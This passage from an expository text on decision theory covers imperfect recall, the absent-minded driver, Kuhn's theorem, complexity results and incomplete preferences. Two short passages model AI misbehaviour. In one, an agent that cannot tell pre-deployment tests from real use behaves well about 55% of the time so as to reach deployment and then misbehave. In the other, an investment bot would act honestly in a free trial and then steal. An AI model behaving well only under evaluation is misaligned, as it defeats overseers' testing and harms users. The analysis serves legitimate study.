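The lists contain only the points at which the agent acts, so the check can miss some forgetting. Suppose the agent reads the board on Monday and has forgotten it by Tuesday, when the first trader arrives. If the tree has no choice node for Monday, I1 and I2 become one information set, every list there is empty, and the tree passes the check, as if the agent had never seen the board. To make the forgetting visible, the modeller can add a Monday node with a single action, such as "go on", and put the notice and the blank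 board in different information sets. Berker and colleagues use nodes like this to show that a modeller can rewrite any lack of information as a lapse of memory. The available strategies are the same with or without the extra node, so adding it matters only if the modeller wants to know what a better memory would be worth.

*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of forgetting. In "A-loss recall", the agent remembers that it made a certain decision but not which action it took. In "signal loss", it forgets something it observed, such as the notice in the merged tree. In the most severe kind, absent-mindedness, a single path passes through the same information set twice, so the agent does not know whether it has been there before. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium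 computation* (2026) points out that absent-mindedness is ruled out if the agent knows how many moves have been made, which it can learn from a clock or a counter.

### Kuhn's theorem

An agent can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, it makes one random draw at the start to select a whole strategy to follow. With a behavioural strategy, it makes a separate draw at each information set it reaches. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that the two are equally powerful if the agent has perfect recall. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each end of the tree with the same probability, whatever chance does, and the reverse is also true.

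An agent can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all of its draws in advance and writing down the results, which together form an ordinary strategy. This works as long as no path visits an information set twice.

Converting a mixed strategy into a behavioural one takes more thought. Suppose the agent follows XX with probability 1/2, HH with probability 1/4 and KK with probability 1/4. It swaps in the first two cases, so the behavioural strategy should swap with probability 3/4 at both I1 and I2. At I3 and I4 the agent has already swapped, which rules out KK. The probability that it is following XX is then (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, so it should accept pepperoni with probability 2/3. Both strategies give mushroom with probability 0.25, pepperoni with 0.25 and anchovy with 0.5.

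In general, the probability of action *a* at information set *I* is

*b*(*a* | *I*) = Pr(the selected strategy fits the record at *I* and chooses *a*) / Pr(the selected strategy fits the record at *I*)

A strategy "fits the record" if it contains all the actions that the agent has taken on the way to *I*. When we multiply these fractions along a path through the tree, each numerator cancels with the next denominator, because the strategies that fit the record so far and choose *a* are the ones that fit the longer record. This leaves only the last numerator, which is the probability of selecting a strategy that leads down this path. Multiplying by the chance probabilities then gives the same result for both versions. The proof needs perfect recall because the formula assumes one record for each information set. If the nodes in *I* had different records, they could need different action probabilities,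 but a behavioural strategy must use the same ones at every node in *I*.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example in which this goes wrong. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She can only score if the choices match. With a mixed strategy, she can draw a side at random at the start, with equal odds, and choose it both times, so the choices always match and the goalkeeper cannot predict the side. No behavioural strategy can do both. If she tosses a coin for each choice, they fail to match half the time, and the only way to be sure of a match is to always pick the same side, which the goalkeeper can predict. The mixed strategy works because the initial draw serves as a kind of memory, so whether to allow mixed strategies depends on whether the agent could keep a record of the draw.

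Absent-mindedness causes the opposite problem. Gimbert and colleagues describe an agent that passes through one information set twice and reaches a certain end only if it plays *a* the first time and *b* the second. An ordinary strategy repeats the same action, so neither it nor any mixture of such strategies can reach that end. A behavioural strategy that plays *a* with probability *x* each time reaches it with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which can be as high as 1/4.

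An agent that maximises expected utility and has perfect recall never needs to randomise, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. The expected utility of a mixture is an average over the strategies in it, so it cannot be higher than that of the best one. This argument assumes that each strategy's value is a single number. Without that assumption, the argument no longer shows that mixtures are unnecessary, and the theorem linking undominated strategies to utility maximisation relies on them.

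### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem of this kind comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he must spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has passed the other. Both exits are therefore in the same information set.

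If he can't randomise, he can either exit at the first opportunity and get 0 or never exit and get 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope is 4 − 6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and its expected payoff is 4/3.

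The dispute is about what he should think when he reaches an exit. If he follows this plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two trips out of three, so 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all his arrivals are at the first. Suppose he assigns probability 3/5 to being there now and reconsiders his plan. If he is at the first exit, continuing with probability *p* from now on is worth 4*p* − 3*p*². If he is at the second, it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Overall, he expects

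(3/5)(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (2/5)(4 − 3*p*)

His expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he sticks to 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan, even though his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. The driver decides only what to do at the exit in front of him, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. He is at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, so continuing is worth (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth (2/5) × 4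 = 1.6. These are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

One could object that the driver will reason in the same way at both exits, so whatever he decides now he will also decide at the other. Tewolde and colleagues also set out a consistent version of this view, using a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as evidence of what it does in the same situation at other times. The driver then has to assign probabilities to whole trips instead of to his current position, and recalculate them for each new value of *p*. Every trip passes at least one exit, so he learns nothing new by arriving at one. The expected payoff is again 4*p* − 3*p*², and the best value of *p* is again 2/3. The view of Aumann and colleagues corresponds to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice causes, combined with beliefs based on how often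 the driver visits each exit.

The calculation that gave 1/3 mixes the two by applying the new *p* at both exits while keeping the 3/5 that came from the old plan. If he had been continuing with probability 1/3 all along, 3/4 of his arrivals would be at the first exit. The argument for changing the plan therefore relies on a belief that the change would make false.

This does not settle which decision theory is right, but a modeller who only wants the best plan doesn't need to know. Tewolde and colleagues confirm that the best plan always passes both tests, but a worse plan can pass them too. Suppose a forgetful agent chooses left or right twice, and gets 2 for going left both times, 1 for going right both times and nothing otherwise. "Always right" passes both tests, because changing only one of the choices lowers the payoff from 1 to 0, but "always left" is better. It is therefore safer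 to compare whole strategies from the start of the problem than to check each decision separately.

Piccione and Rubinstein, replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), wrote that they had aimed to point out major problems with the usual model of imperfect recall. Problems also arise in Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, which lets information sets overlap, so that what the agent considers possible at one node need not match what it considers possible at another. Board finds a case where the best plan is no longer best when the time comes to act, and shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. With ordinary information sets, the answer of 2/3 has held up. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) rebuilds the problem in a different formalism, with independent sources of randomness at the two exits, and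 reaches the same answer.

The driver's beliefs also depend on his own plan, which cannot happen with perfect recall. He assigns probability 1/(1 + *p*) to being at the first exit, which he cannot calculate without knowing his plan. The same is true of the pizza agent that forgets the notice. When it meets the second trader, the probability that there was a notice is 0.8 if it always swaps, but 1 if it swaps only after a notice.

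Absent-mindedness has a use in testing AI systems. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe an agent that faces up to two simulated tests before deployment and cannot tell a test from the real thing. Misbehaving in a test ends the problem with a payoff of 0. After deployment, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If there is a fresh four-in-five chance of a test each time, and the agent behaves well with probability *g*, its expected payoff is

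(10 − 9*g*)(0.2 + 0.16*g* + 0.64*g*²)

The second bracket is the probability that the agent reaches deployment. The payoff is highest at *g* ≈ 0.55, so an agent that would always misbehave if it knew it was deployed now behaves well slightly more than half the time. The calculation assumes that the tests are indistinguishable from deployment and that the agent does not remember them.

### How forgetting makes the problem harder

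With perfect recall and numerical payoffs, a computer can find the best strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the tree. If the agent can forget, even without absent-mindedness, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore also solve many other problems that seem to have no such method.

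Tewolde and colleagues' 2023 paper has a short proof that the problem is at least this hard. It starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three variables, as in "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". In the corresponding decision problem, chance picks a clause and the agent is asked for the value of each variable in it, one at a time. The agent knows which variable each question is about, but forgets its other answers and never learns which clause chance picked. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause and 0 if not. Each variable has one information set, so the agent has to give the same answer about it in every clause. It can therefore be certain of getting 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole list. If the agent remembered its earlier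 answers, it could change its answer about a variable from one clause to the next, and the problem would be easy.

Absent-mindedness makes an exact answer even harder to find. When a path visits an information set several times, the probabilities chosen there multiply, so the expected payoff is a polynomial, like the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*². Gimbert and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that every polynomial is the payoff of some forgetful agent. Deciding whether such an agent can get a positive payoff is therefore as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class of problems, called ∃ℝ, contains all of NP and probably more. The best probabilities may also be irrational, so a computer may be unable to write them exactly. If a small error is acceptable, the problem is NP-complete again.

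If the agent forgets only which action it took at a known point (A-loss recall), a computer can still find the best strategy in polynomial time. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) extend this result to some problems that become A-loss problems when the modeller reorders the agent's actions. They also show that every problem without absent-mindedness has an equivalent A-loss version, although it can be exponentially larger.

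Tewolde and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice on 61 new test problems, some with millions of nodes. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, did not finish on trees with more than about 100,000 nodes in the simulation problems and about 20,000 in the others. The alternative is to give up the guarantee and adjust the strategy step by step until no small change improves it. Regret matching, one such method, shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. One version settled on an answer in 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for ordinary gradient descent, and was usually much faster. On the listed problems for which Gurobi had found the best answer, the step-by-step methods found it too. But they also constructed a case in which all of these methods stop at an answer arbitrarily far from the best.

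All of these results use numerical payoffs. A complete ranking is a special case of a partial order, so finding undominated strategies for every partial order is at least as hard in general.

### What a better memory is worth

Berker and colleagues use the "value of recall" to measure how much an agent loses by forgetting. The value of recall is the agent's best expected payoff with perfect recall divided by its best expected payoff without it. They find the payoff with perfect recall by splitting the information sets as in step 3 of the check. A driver who could tell the exits apart would always get home and receive 4, so the value of recall in his problem is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

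Only absent-mindedness and chance can make this ratio greater than 1. Without chance, a strategy that does not randomise follows a single path. If that path visits each information set at most once, the agent can fix every action in advance and has nothing to remember. With absent-mindedness, the ratio can grow very quickly. In one of Berker and colleagues' examples, an agent must play left *n*/2 times and then right *n*/2 times, but its memory resets after every move. It can't do better than toss a coin each time, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With chance alone, the ratio is smaller. In another example, chance picks one of *n* options, and the agent has to name the option twice but forgets it after the first time. It succeeds with probability 1/*n*, whereas an agent with perfect recall always succeeds.

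With a single agent, a better memory can never lower the best expected payoff, because the agent can ignore what it remembers. But a better memory can lower that payoff when there is a second player. Berker and colleagues describe an investment bot that behaves honestly because it cannot tell a free trial from actual use. If it could, it would behave well in the trial and then steal the money, so the customer would refuse to deal with it and both would be worse off.

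The ratio depends on the payoffs, which a modeller may not know. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, therefore ask how large it could be for any nonnegative payoffs, in problems without absent-mindedness. They take a strategy available with perfect recall and look at the ends of the tree it can reach. Two of these ends conflict if a forgetful agent would need to take different actions at the same information set to reach them. The more conflicts there are, the more a forgetful agent has to give up. The exact maximum comes from a problem in graph theory and need not be a whole number. In one example, five ends form a ring in which each conflicts with two others. The forgetful agent can keep at most two of the five, and the value of recall is 5/2. Deciding whether the maximum reaches a given level is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists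 believe to be strictly harder than NP.

In the pizza problem, suppose again that the agent forgets the notice after the first swap, so that I3 and I4 merge. If its payoff depends only on the final pizza, the choice between pepperoni and anchovy has the same answer after a notice as after a blank board. The agent therefore loses nothing by forgetting, and the value of recall is 1. But if the payoff can depend on the whole history, the agent might get 2.5 for accepting pepperoni after a notice, 10 for refusing it after a blank board, and nothing otherwise. An agent that remembers the notice can follow XH and expect 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. An agent that forgets it must accept in both cases or refuse in both, and can expect only 1. The value of recall is then 2, the highest possible in this tree.

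## Ranking outcomes when some cannot be compared

The value of recall needs a numerical payoff for every outcome, but the pizza agent has only a ranking with gaps. A modeller can find such a ranking by asking two questions about each pair of outcomes X and Y: is X at least as good as Y, and is Y at least as good as X? One yes means a strict preference, two mean indifference, and two noes mean that the pair is incomparable. For the three pizzas that the agent can end up with, the answers are:

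| Is the row at least as good as the column? | Mushroom (A) | Anchovy (B) | Pepperoni (A+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom (A) | yes | no | no |
| Anchovy (B) | no | yes | no |
| Pepperoni (A+) | yes | no | yes |

People often say "I don't mind" both when they are indifferent between two options and when they cannot compare them, and a modeller who only watches their choices may see no difference. The small-improvement test can tell the two cases apart. Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* describes Mira, a collector who cannot decide whether to trade two of her marbles for four matchsticks. She still cannot decide when the offer rises to five, so she was not indifferent to the original offer. If she had been, the extra matchstick would have led her to accept.

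The test can prove incomparability but not indifference. If the fifth matchstick had settled Mira's choice, she might have been indifferent before, or the options might have been incomparable until a whole matchstick made one of them better. To test further for incomparability, the modeller would have to try a smaller improvement or make the offer slightly worse.

### Transitivity and Suzumura consistency

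A preorder is a relation that is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive. In strict mathematical usage, a partial order is a preorder in which no two different outcomes tie. The pizza ranking has no ties, so it is a partial order in both the strict and the looser sense.

If sausage is at least as good as pepperoni and pepperoni is at least as good as mushroom, transitivity implies that sausage is at least as good as mushroom, so the modeller does not need to ask. Transitivity also guarantees that any finite menu contains at least one option to which the agent prefers no other. Incomparability is not transitive, because the agent cannot compare mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

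Transitivity can also require comparisons that the agent has never made. An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to cheese must then prefer pepperoni to cheese, even if it has no view on that pair. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore mostly assumes a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. In symbols, with ≽ for "at least as good as" and ≻ for strict preference:

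if X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ … ≽ Xₙ, then not Xₙ ≻ X₁.

The agent may have no view on pepperoni and cheese, but it may not hold that cheese is at least as good as pepperoni.

Petersen takes three results about this condition from Bossert and Suzumura. If a ranking meets the condition, the agent's preferences can never force the agent through a series of trades to a sure loss. A ranking has a completion if and only if it meets the condition. A complete ranking that meets the condition is also transitive. If a modeller wrongly records the pizza agent as indifferent between anchovy and mushroom, and also between anchovy and pepperoni, the ranking breaks the condition and has no completion. A check for cycles made up only of strict preferences would miss this mistake.

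### The five completions

If ties are allowed, the pizza ranking has five completions instead of three. Since the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, we can set mushroom at 0 and pepperoni at 1. The only number left to choose is the value of anchovy, *b*:

| Completion, from worst to best | Value of anchovy |
|---|---|
| Anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni | *b* < 0 |
| Anchovy and mushroom tied, then pepperoni | *b* = 0 |
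| Mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni | 0 < *b* < 1 |
| Mushroom, then anchovy and pepperoni tied | *b* = 1 |
| Mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy | *b* > 1 |

Wentworth values mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy at 2, 3 and 1, which gives *b* = −1 on this scale. Lorell values them at 1, 2 and 3, which gives *b* = 2. A weighted average of their values, with weight λ on Wentworth's, gives *b* = 2 − 3λ. As λ falls from 1 to 0, this average passes through all five completions. Equal weights give *b* = 0.5.

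The only comparison shared by all five completions is that pepperoni is better than mushroom, which is also the only comparison in the original ranking. In general, every preorder consists of exactly the comparisons that all its completions share.

### Sets of utility functions

We can therefore represent an incomplete ranking with a set *U* of utility functions:

X ≽ Y if and only if *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) for every *u* in *U*.

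The agent strictly prefers X to Y if every function gives X at least as high a value as Y and some function gives X a higher one. If one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher, X and Y are incomparable. The set need not include every completion. For the three pizzas, *b* = −1 and *b* = 2 are enough, but *b* = −1 and *b* = 0.5 are not, because both put pepperoni above anchovy.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, mentions that a set of utility functions can represent either several people who must agree or one person who is unsure about their own future tastes.

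To compare lotteries, we replace each value with an expected value. A lottery that gives pepperoni with probability *p*, anchovy with probability *q*, and otherwise mushroom is worth *p* + *qb*. An even chance of pepperoni or anchovy is therefore worth 0 to Wentworth (*b* = −1) and 1.5 to Lorell (*b* = 2), while mushroom is worth 0 to both. Wentworth is indifferent between the lottery and mushroom, and Lorell prefers the lottery. By the definition above, the pair strictly prefer the lottery, but they would turn it down under their own trading rule, which requires both of them to like the new pizza better. The modeller has to decide which rule applies, although the choice matters only when someone is exactly indifferent. If the chance of pepperoni were 51% instead of 50%, the pair would swap mushroom for the lottery under either rule, and at 49% they would not swap under either.

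The ranking of pizzas alone does not determine these results. If the set contained *b* = −10 and *b* = 11 instead, the ranking of pizzas would be the same, but the even lottery would be worth −4.5 at one end and 6 at the other, and so would be incomparable with mushroom. The modeller therefore needs to ask about lotteries too, and here two questions are enough:

1. Of the lotteries between pepperoni and anchovy, what is the lowest chance of pepperoni, *s*, that makes the lottery at least as good as mushroom? The lowest value of *b* is then −*s*/(1 − *s*).
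2. Of the lotteries between anchovy and mushroom, what is the highest chance of anchovy, *r*, at which pepperoni is still at least as good as the lottery? The highest value of *b* is then 1/*r*.

The pair would answer one half to both, which gives −1 and 2. Nau (2006) proves a general version in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* for finitely many outcomes, including a best and a worst one. Each preference the agent states rules out some utility functions. The remaining functions form a closed convex set, meaning it contains its limits and every average of its members. A preference follows from the agent's statements exactly when all these functions agree on it.

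### The theorems of Aumann and of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

When can a modeller be sure that suitable utility functions exist? Aumann's 1962 theorem covers lotteries over finitely many outcomes. It assumes that the agent's preferences form a preorder and satisfy independence, so that L ≽ M exactly when *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N, for any lottery N and any *p* above 0 and up to 1. It also needs a weak form of continuity, which Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, restates: if the agent prefers N to M, then for any lottery L there is a *p* strictly between 0 and 1 such that it does not prefer *p*L + (1 − *p*)M to N. Under these assumptions there is at least one utility function for which

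- if L ≻ M, then EU(L) > EU(M), and
- if the agent is indifferent between L and M, then EU(L) = EU(M).

An agent violates the continuity condition if it prefers mushroom to cheese but would give up mushroom for a lottery that offers any chance of sausage, however small, and cheese otherwise. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences. The lottery's expected utility would have to stay above mushroom's utility while approaching cheese's as the chance of sausage shrank towards zero. Cheese would then have at least as much utility as mushroom, which contradicts the agent's preference for mushroom.

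Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that an agent that maximises Aumann's function always chooses an option to which it prefers no other available option. But the function ranks every pair of options, so it cannot show which pairs the agent cannot compare. Aumann published a correction to the 1962 paper in 1964 because another of its results, Theorem B, is false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

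Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved a theorem in 2004 that does recover the gaps. As Leonetti restates it, the possible prizes form a compact metric space, a condition that every finite set of outcomes meets. Two statements about a preference relation between lotteries are then equivalent:

- The relation is a preorder that satisfies independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if L₁, L₂, … approach L and M₁, M₂, … approach M, and each Lₙ ≽ Mₙ, then L ≽ M.
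- There is a nonempty set *U* of continuous utility functions such that L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every *u* in *U*.

Two sets of functions represent the same preferences exactly when the same functions can be built from both by multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, averaging and taking limits. The set *U* is unique in this sense. For the pizza pair, the two values −1 and 2 therefore represent the same preferences as the interval between them.

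Leonetti studies lotteries with finitely many possible results when the outcomes do not form a compact metric space. A similar theorem holds if the outcomes are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it fails for every uncountable set. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) finds a similar boundary between countable and uncountable dimensions in a more abstract setting.

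The sets that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok describe can include functions that treat a strict preference as a tie. Wentworth's function does this with mushroom and the even lottery between pepperoni and anchovy. An agent that maximised his function alone might keep the mushroom, even though the set as a whole favours the lottery. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that a modeller can always choose a set without such functions. In the pizza example, every *b* strictly between −1 and 2 works. Evren instead changes the continuity condition, which gives a theorem for preferences like those of the pair's own trading rule. Under that rule, every function must strictly favour the preferred option.

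### Love and money

A single person can have a set of utility functions because they have no exact exchange rate between two things they care about. Thornley gives the example of someone who cares about love and money and is choosing between careers. Each career has a score for both, and the weight on love is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money. One career is at least as good as another if its weighted score is at least as high at both ends of this range. The weights in between cannot change the result, because each weighted score changes linearly with the weight.

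| Option | Love, money | Score with weight 0.4 on love | Score with weight 0.6 on love |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant (A) | 0, 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise (A+) | 0, 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician (B) | 10, 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% chance of A+, 90% chance of B | 9, 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The raise improves accountancy at both weights, but music is incomparable with accountancy both before and after the raise. A raise that took accountancy's money score above 15 would make it the better option, since 0.4 × 15 equals music's highest score of 6. Music is better when accountancy's money score is below about 6.7. A modeller who did not know the weights could work them out from these two switching points.

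The lottery in the last row is incomparable with A, even though it offers a chance of A+ and never gives anything worse than A. It is better than A only when the chance of A+ is above 10/13 (about 77%). With a lower chance, it offers too little money for someone who puts a weight of only 0.4 on love.

### Lederman's objection

Sets of utility functions can also recommend a lottery when the agent doesn't prefer any of its prizes to what she has. Suppose that Mira values each extra matchstick as much as the last, and likewise each extra marble, and neither likes nor dislikes risk. She has no preference between keeping what she has, (0, 0), and gaining four matchsticks but losing two marbles, (4, −2). She also has no preference between (0, 0) and (−2, 4). Someone offers her a coin toss that gives (4, −2) on heads and (−2, 4) on tails. On average she would gain one matchstick and one marble,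 and she would accept (1, 1), so the set recommends the toss.

If matchsticks have weight *w* and marbles have weight 1 − *w*, then (4, −2) is worth 6*w* − 2 and (−2, 4) is worth 4 − 6*w*. Suppose Mira's weights run from 0.25 to 0.75. Each prize is then worth between −0.5 and 2.5, depending on *w*, so neither is comparable with (0, 0). The coin toss is worth the average of the two prizes, which is 1 at every weight, so Mira must prefer it to (0, 0). This case arises only if the range of weights is wide enough. With the career chooser's range of 0.4 to 0.6, both prizes would be better than (0, 0).

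Lederman doubts that Mira should prefer the toss, and proposes a principle called Negative Dominance:

If an agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, then it prefers some possible outcome of L to some possible outcome of M.

Every plausible theory for complete preferences satisfies this principle. Mira does not care about gambling for its own sake, so if she prefers the toss, it should be because of its prizes. But she prefers neither prize to what she already has.

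The obvious suspect is the averaging across two goods. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) has the same average as the toss, although the toss always combines a gain with a loss. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, shows that the problem goes deeper. It is enough to assume that Mira values a bet at its average when its prizes differ in only one of the goods. Independence does the rest:

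1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By Independence, a fair four-sided die with these four prizes is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Improve two of the prizes by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By Independence, the new die is better than the old one, and so better than (0, 0).
3. Two faces of the new die, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), both give four marbles, so an even chance of one or the other is as good as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), both give four matchsticks, and an even chance of these is as good as (4, −2). By Independence, the new die is as good as the coin toss.

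Mira must therefore prefer the toss to (0, 0), which violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that the conflict remains even if she accepts some trades between the two goods, is risk-averse, or gets less from each extra marble than from the one before.

### What each way out costs

A modeller who keeps Independence can go on using sets of utility functions, but Mira must then prefer a lottery for some reason other than her preferences between its prizes. It also seems strange that she has no preference between any two of (0, 0), (4, −2) and (−2, 4) when offered all three, but must prefer a coin flip between the last two to (0, 0). One reply is that she should not choose (0, 0) from the three options either. Evren discusses a notion of rational choice that excludes it, and a rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi also excludes it. Lederman finds this implausible, because Mira may choose (0,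 0) when only one of the trades is on offer.

A better explanation is available if one of the options is always better for Mira and it is merely indeterminate which. The values of the two prizes add up to 2 at every weight, so at least one prize is always better than (0, 0). The toss could then be determinately better than (0, 0) even though neither prize is. This explanation does not help anyone who thinks that some options really have no ranking.

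A modeller can keep Negative Dominance by giving up Independence. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that satisfies stochastic dominance and in which the agent values a lottery at its average only if it can compare all the prizes with one another. Under this theory, Mira prefers an even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) to what she has, but need not prefer the coin toss. The drawback is that the die in step 1 is no longer as good as (0, 0), although it only combines two bets that are each as good as (0, 0). Risk aversion, the usual reason for rejecting Independence, does not seem to explain this. Lederman also has no simple formula for computing preferences in this theory, whereas with a set of utility functions a modeller only has to compare expected values.

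Dropping the assumption about bets on a single good allows both principles to be kept. Lederman proves that a set of utility functions is compatible with Negative Dominance if it includes every function that never falls when either good increases. But this set is so large that it leaves most lotteries unranked. Mira would have no preference between what she has and an even chance of winning a hundred marbles or losing one. The last option is to require complete preferences, which satisfy Negative Dominance automatically but rule out the gaps that the model was supposed to represent.

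The conflict arises only when an agent can mix options that are incomparable with its current one for opposite reasons, which does not happen with Wentworth and Lorell's own list of toppings. Mushroom and pepperoni are both incomparable with anchovy, but Lorell prefers anchovy to both, and so to any lottery between them. The conflict would arise if the list also included olive, worth 3.5 to Wentworth and 0.5 to Lorell. Like anchovy, olive is incomparable with mushroom, which is worth 2 to Wentworth and 1 to Lorell. An even chance of anchovy or olive is worth 2.25 to Wentworth and 1.75 to Lorell, so both would swap their mushroom pizza for the lottery, but one of them would regret it whichever pizza arrived.

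## Deciding when one strategy is better than another

The pizza agent has a ranking of pizzas, but it has to choose between strategies, and the same strategy can lead to different pizzas on different days. It could compare two strategies scenario by scenario, or it could look only at how likely each pizza is overall. The scenarios depend on whether the second trader comes and whether there is a notice on the board:

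| Strategy | Comes, notice (0.4) | Comes, no notice (0.1) | Doesn't come, notice (0.1) | Doesn't come, no notice (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KK | A | A | A | A |
| KH | A | B | A | B |
| KX | A | A+ | A | B |
| HK | B | A | B | A |
| HH | B | B | B | B |
| HX | B | A+ | B | B |
| XK | A+ | A | B | A |
| XH | A+ | B | B | B |
| XX | A+ | A+ | B | B |

As before, the first letter is the response to a notice and the second is the response to a blank board. K means keeping the mushroom pizza (A), H means swapping it for anchovy (B) and holding on to that, and X means swapping and then taking pepperoni (A+) if the second trader comes.

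### Statewise dominance

One strategy statewise dominates another if its result is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. Few people object to this test, because an agent that switches to the dominating strategy cannot end up with a worse result.

In the pizza problem, no strategy statewise dominates any other. The agent's only strict preference is for pepperoni over mushroom, so a dominating strategy would have to give pepperoni in place of mushroom in at least one scenario and the same pizza in the rest. But any strategy that can give pepperoni can also give anchovy in place of mushroom, and the agent cannot compare those two. For example, XX gives a better pizza than KH in the first scenario and the same pizza in the last, but their results in the other two are incomparable.

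The test only makes sense if the agent's choice does not affect which scenario occurs. Bales and colleagues describe someone who hears an air-raid siren and thinks, "Either I will die in the raid or I won't, and in both cases I would rather not sit in an uncomfortable shelter." Ignoring the siren seems to dominate only because this reasoning omits that sheltering makes death less likely. They therefore apply dominance only where the probabilities of the scenarios do not depend on the choice. Doody, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, thinks it is enough that the choice does not cause the scenario. The pizza problem meets both conditions.

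### Stochastic dominance

The second test ignores the scenarios and compares lotteries. A set of outcomes is closed upwards if, for every outcome in it, it also contains everything at least as good. Lottery L stochastically dominates lottery M if

L(*U*) ≥ M(*U*) for every upward-closed set *U*, and L(*U*) > M(*U*) for at least one,

where L(*U*) is the probability that L gives an outcome in *U*.

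Apart from the empty set and the set of all three pizzas, the upward-closed sets are {A+}, {B}, {B, A+} and {A, A+}. The set {A} is not upward-closed, because pepperoni is better than mushroom. The condition for {B} requires L to give anchovy at least as often as M does. The condition for {A, A+} requires L to give mushroom or pepperoni at least as often as M does, and therefore anchovy no more often. So the two lotteries must have the same probability of anchovy, and L must have a higher probability of pepperoni.

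With this shortcut, we can compare the strategies using their lotteries. KH, HK and XX all give anchovy with probability 0.5. The rest of the time, XX gives pepperoni, while KH and HK give mushroom. XX therefore stochastically dominates KH and HK.

KX gives anchovy with probability 0.4. None of the other eight strategies does, so none of them dominates KX. But suppose the agent makes a random draw at the start and follows XX with probability 0.8 and KK with probability 0.2:

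| | Mushroom (A) | Anchovy (B) | Pepperoni (A+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × XX | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 × KK | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| KX | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The mixture gives anchovy exactly as often as KX does and shifts 0.3 of the probability of mushroom to pepperoni, so it dominates KX. It isn't the best mixture, but one dominating mixture is enough to rule KX out. Wentworth and Lorell use the same method in *Why Not Subagents?*, where the two subagents agree to give up their vetoes at random, with the odds set so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of some of the mushroom.

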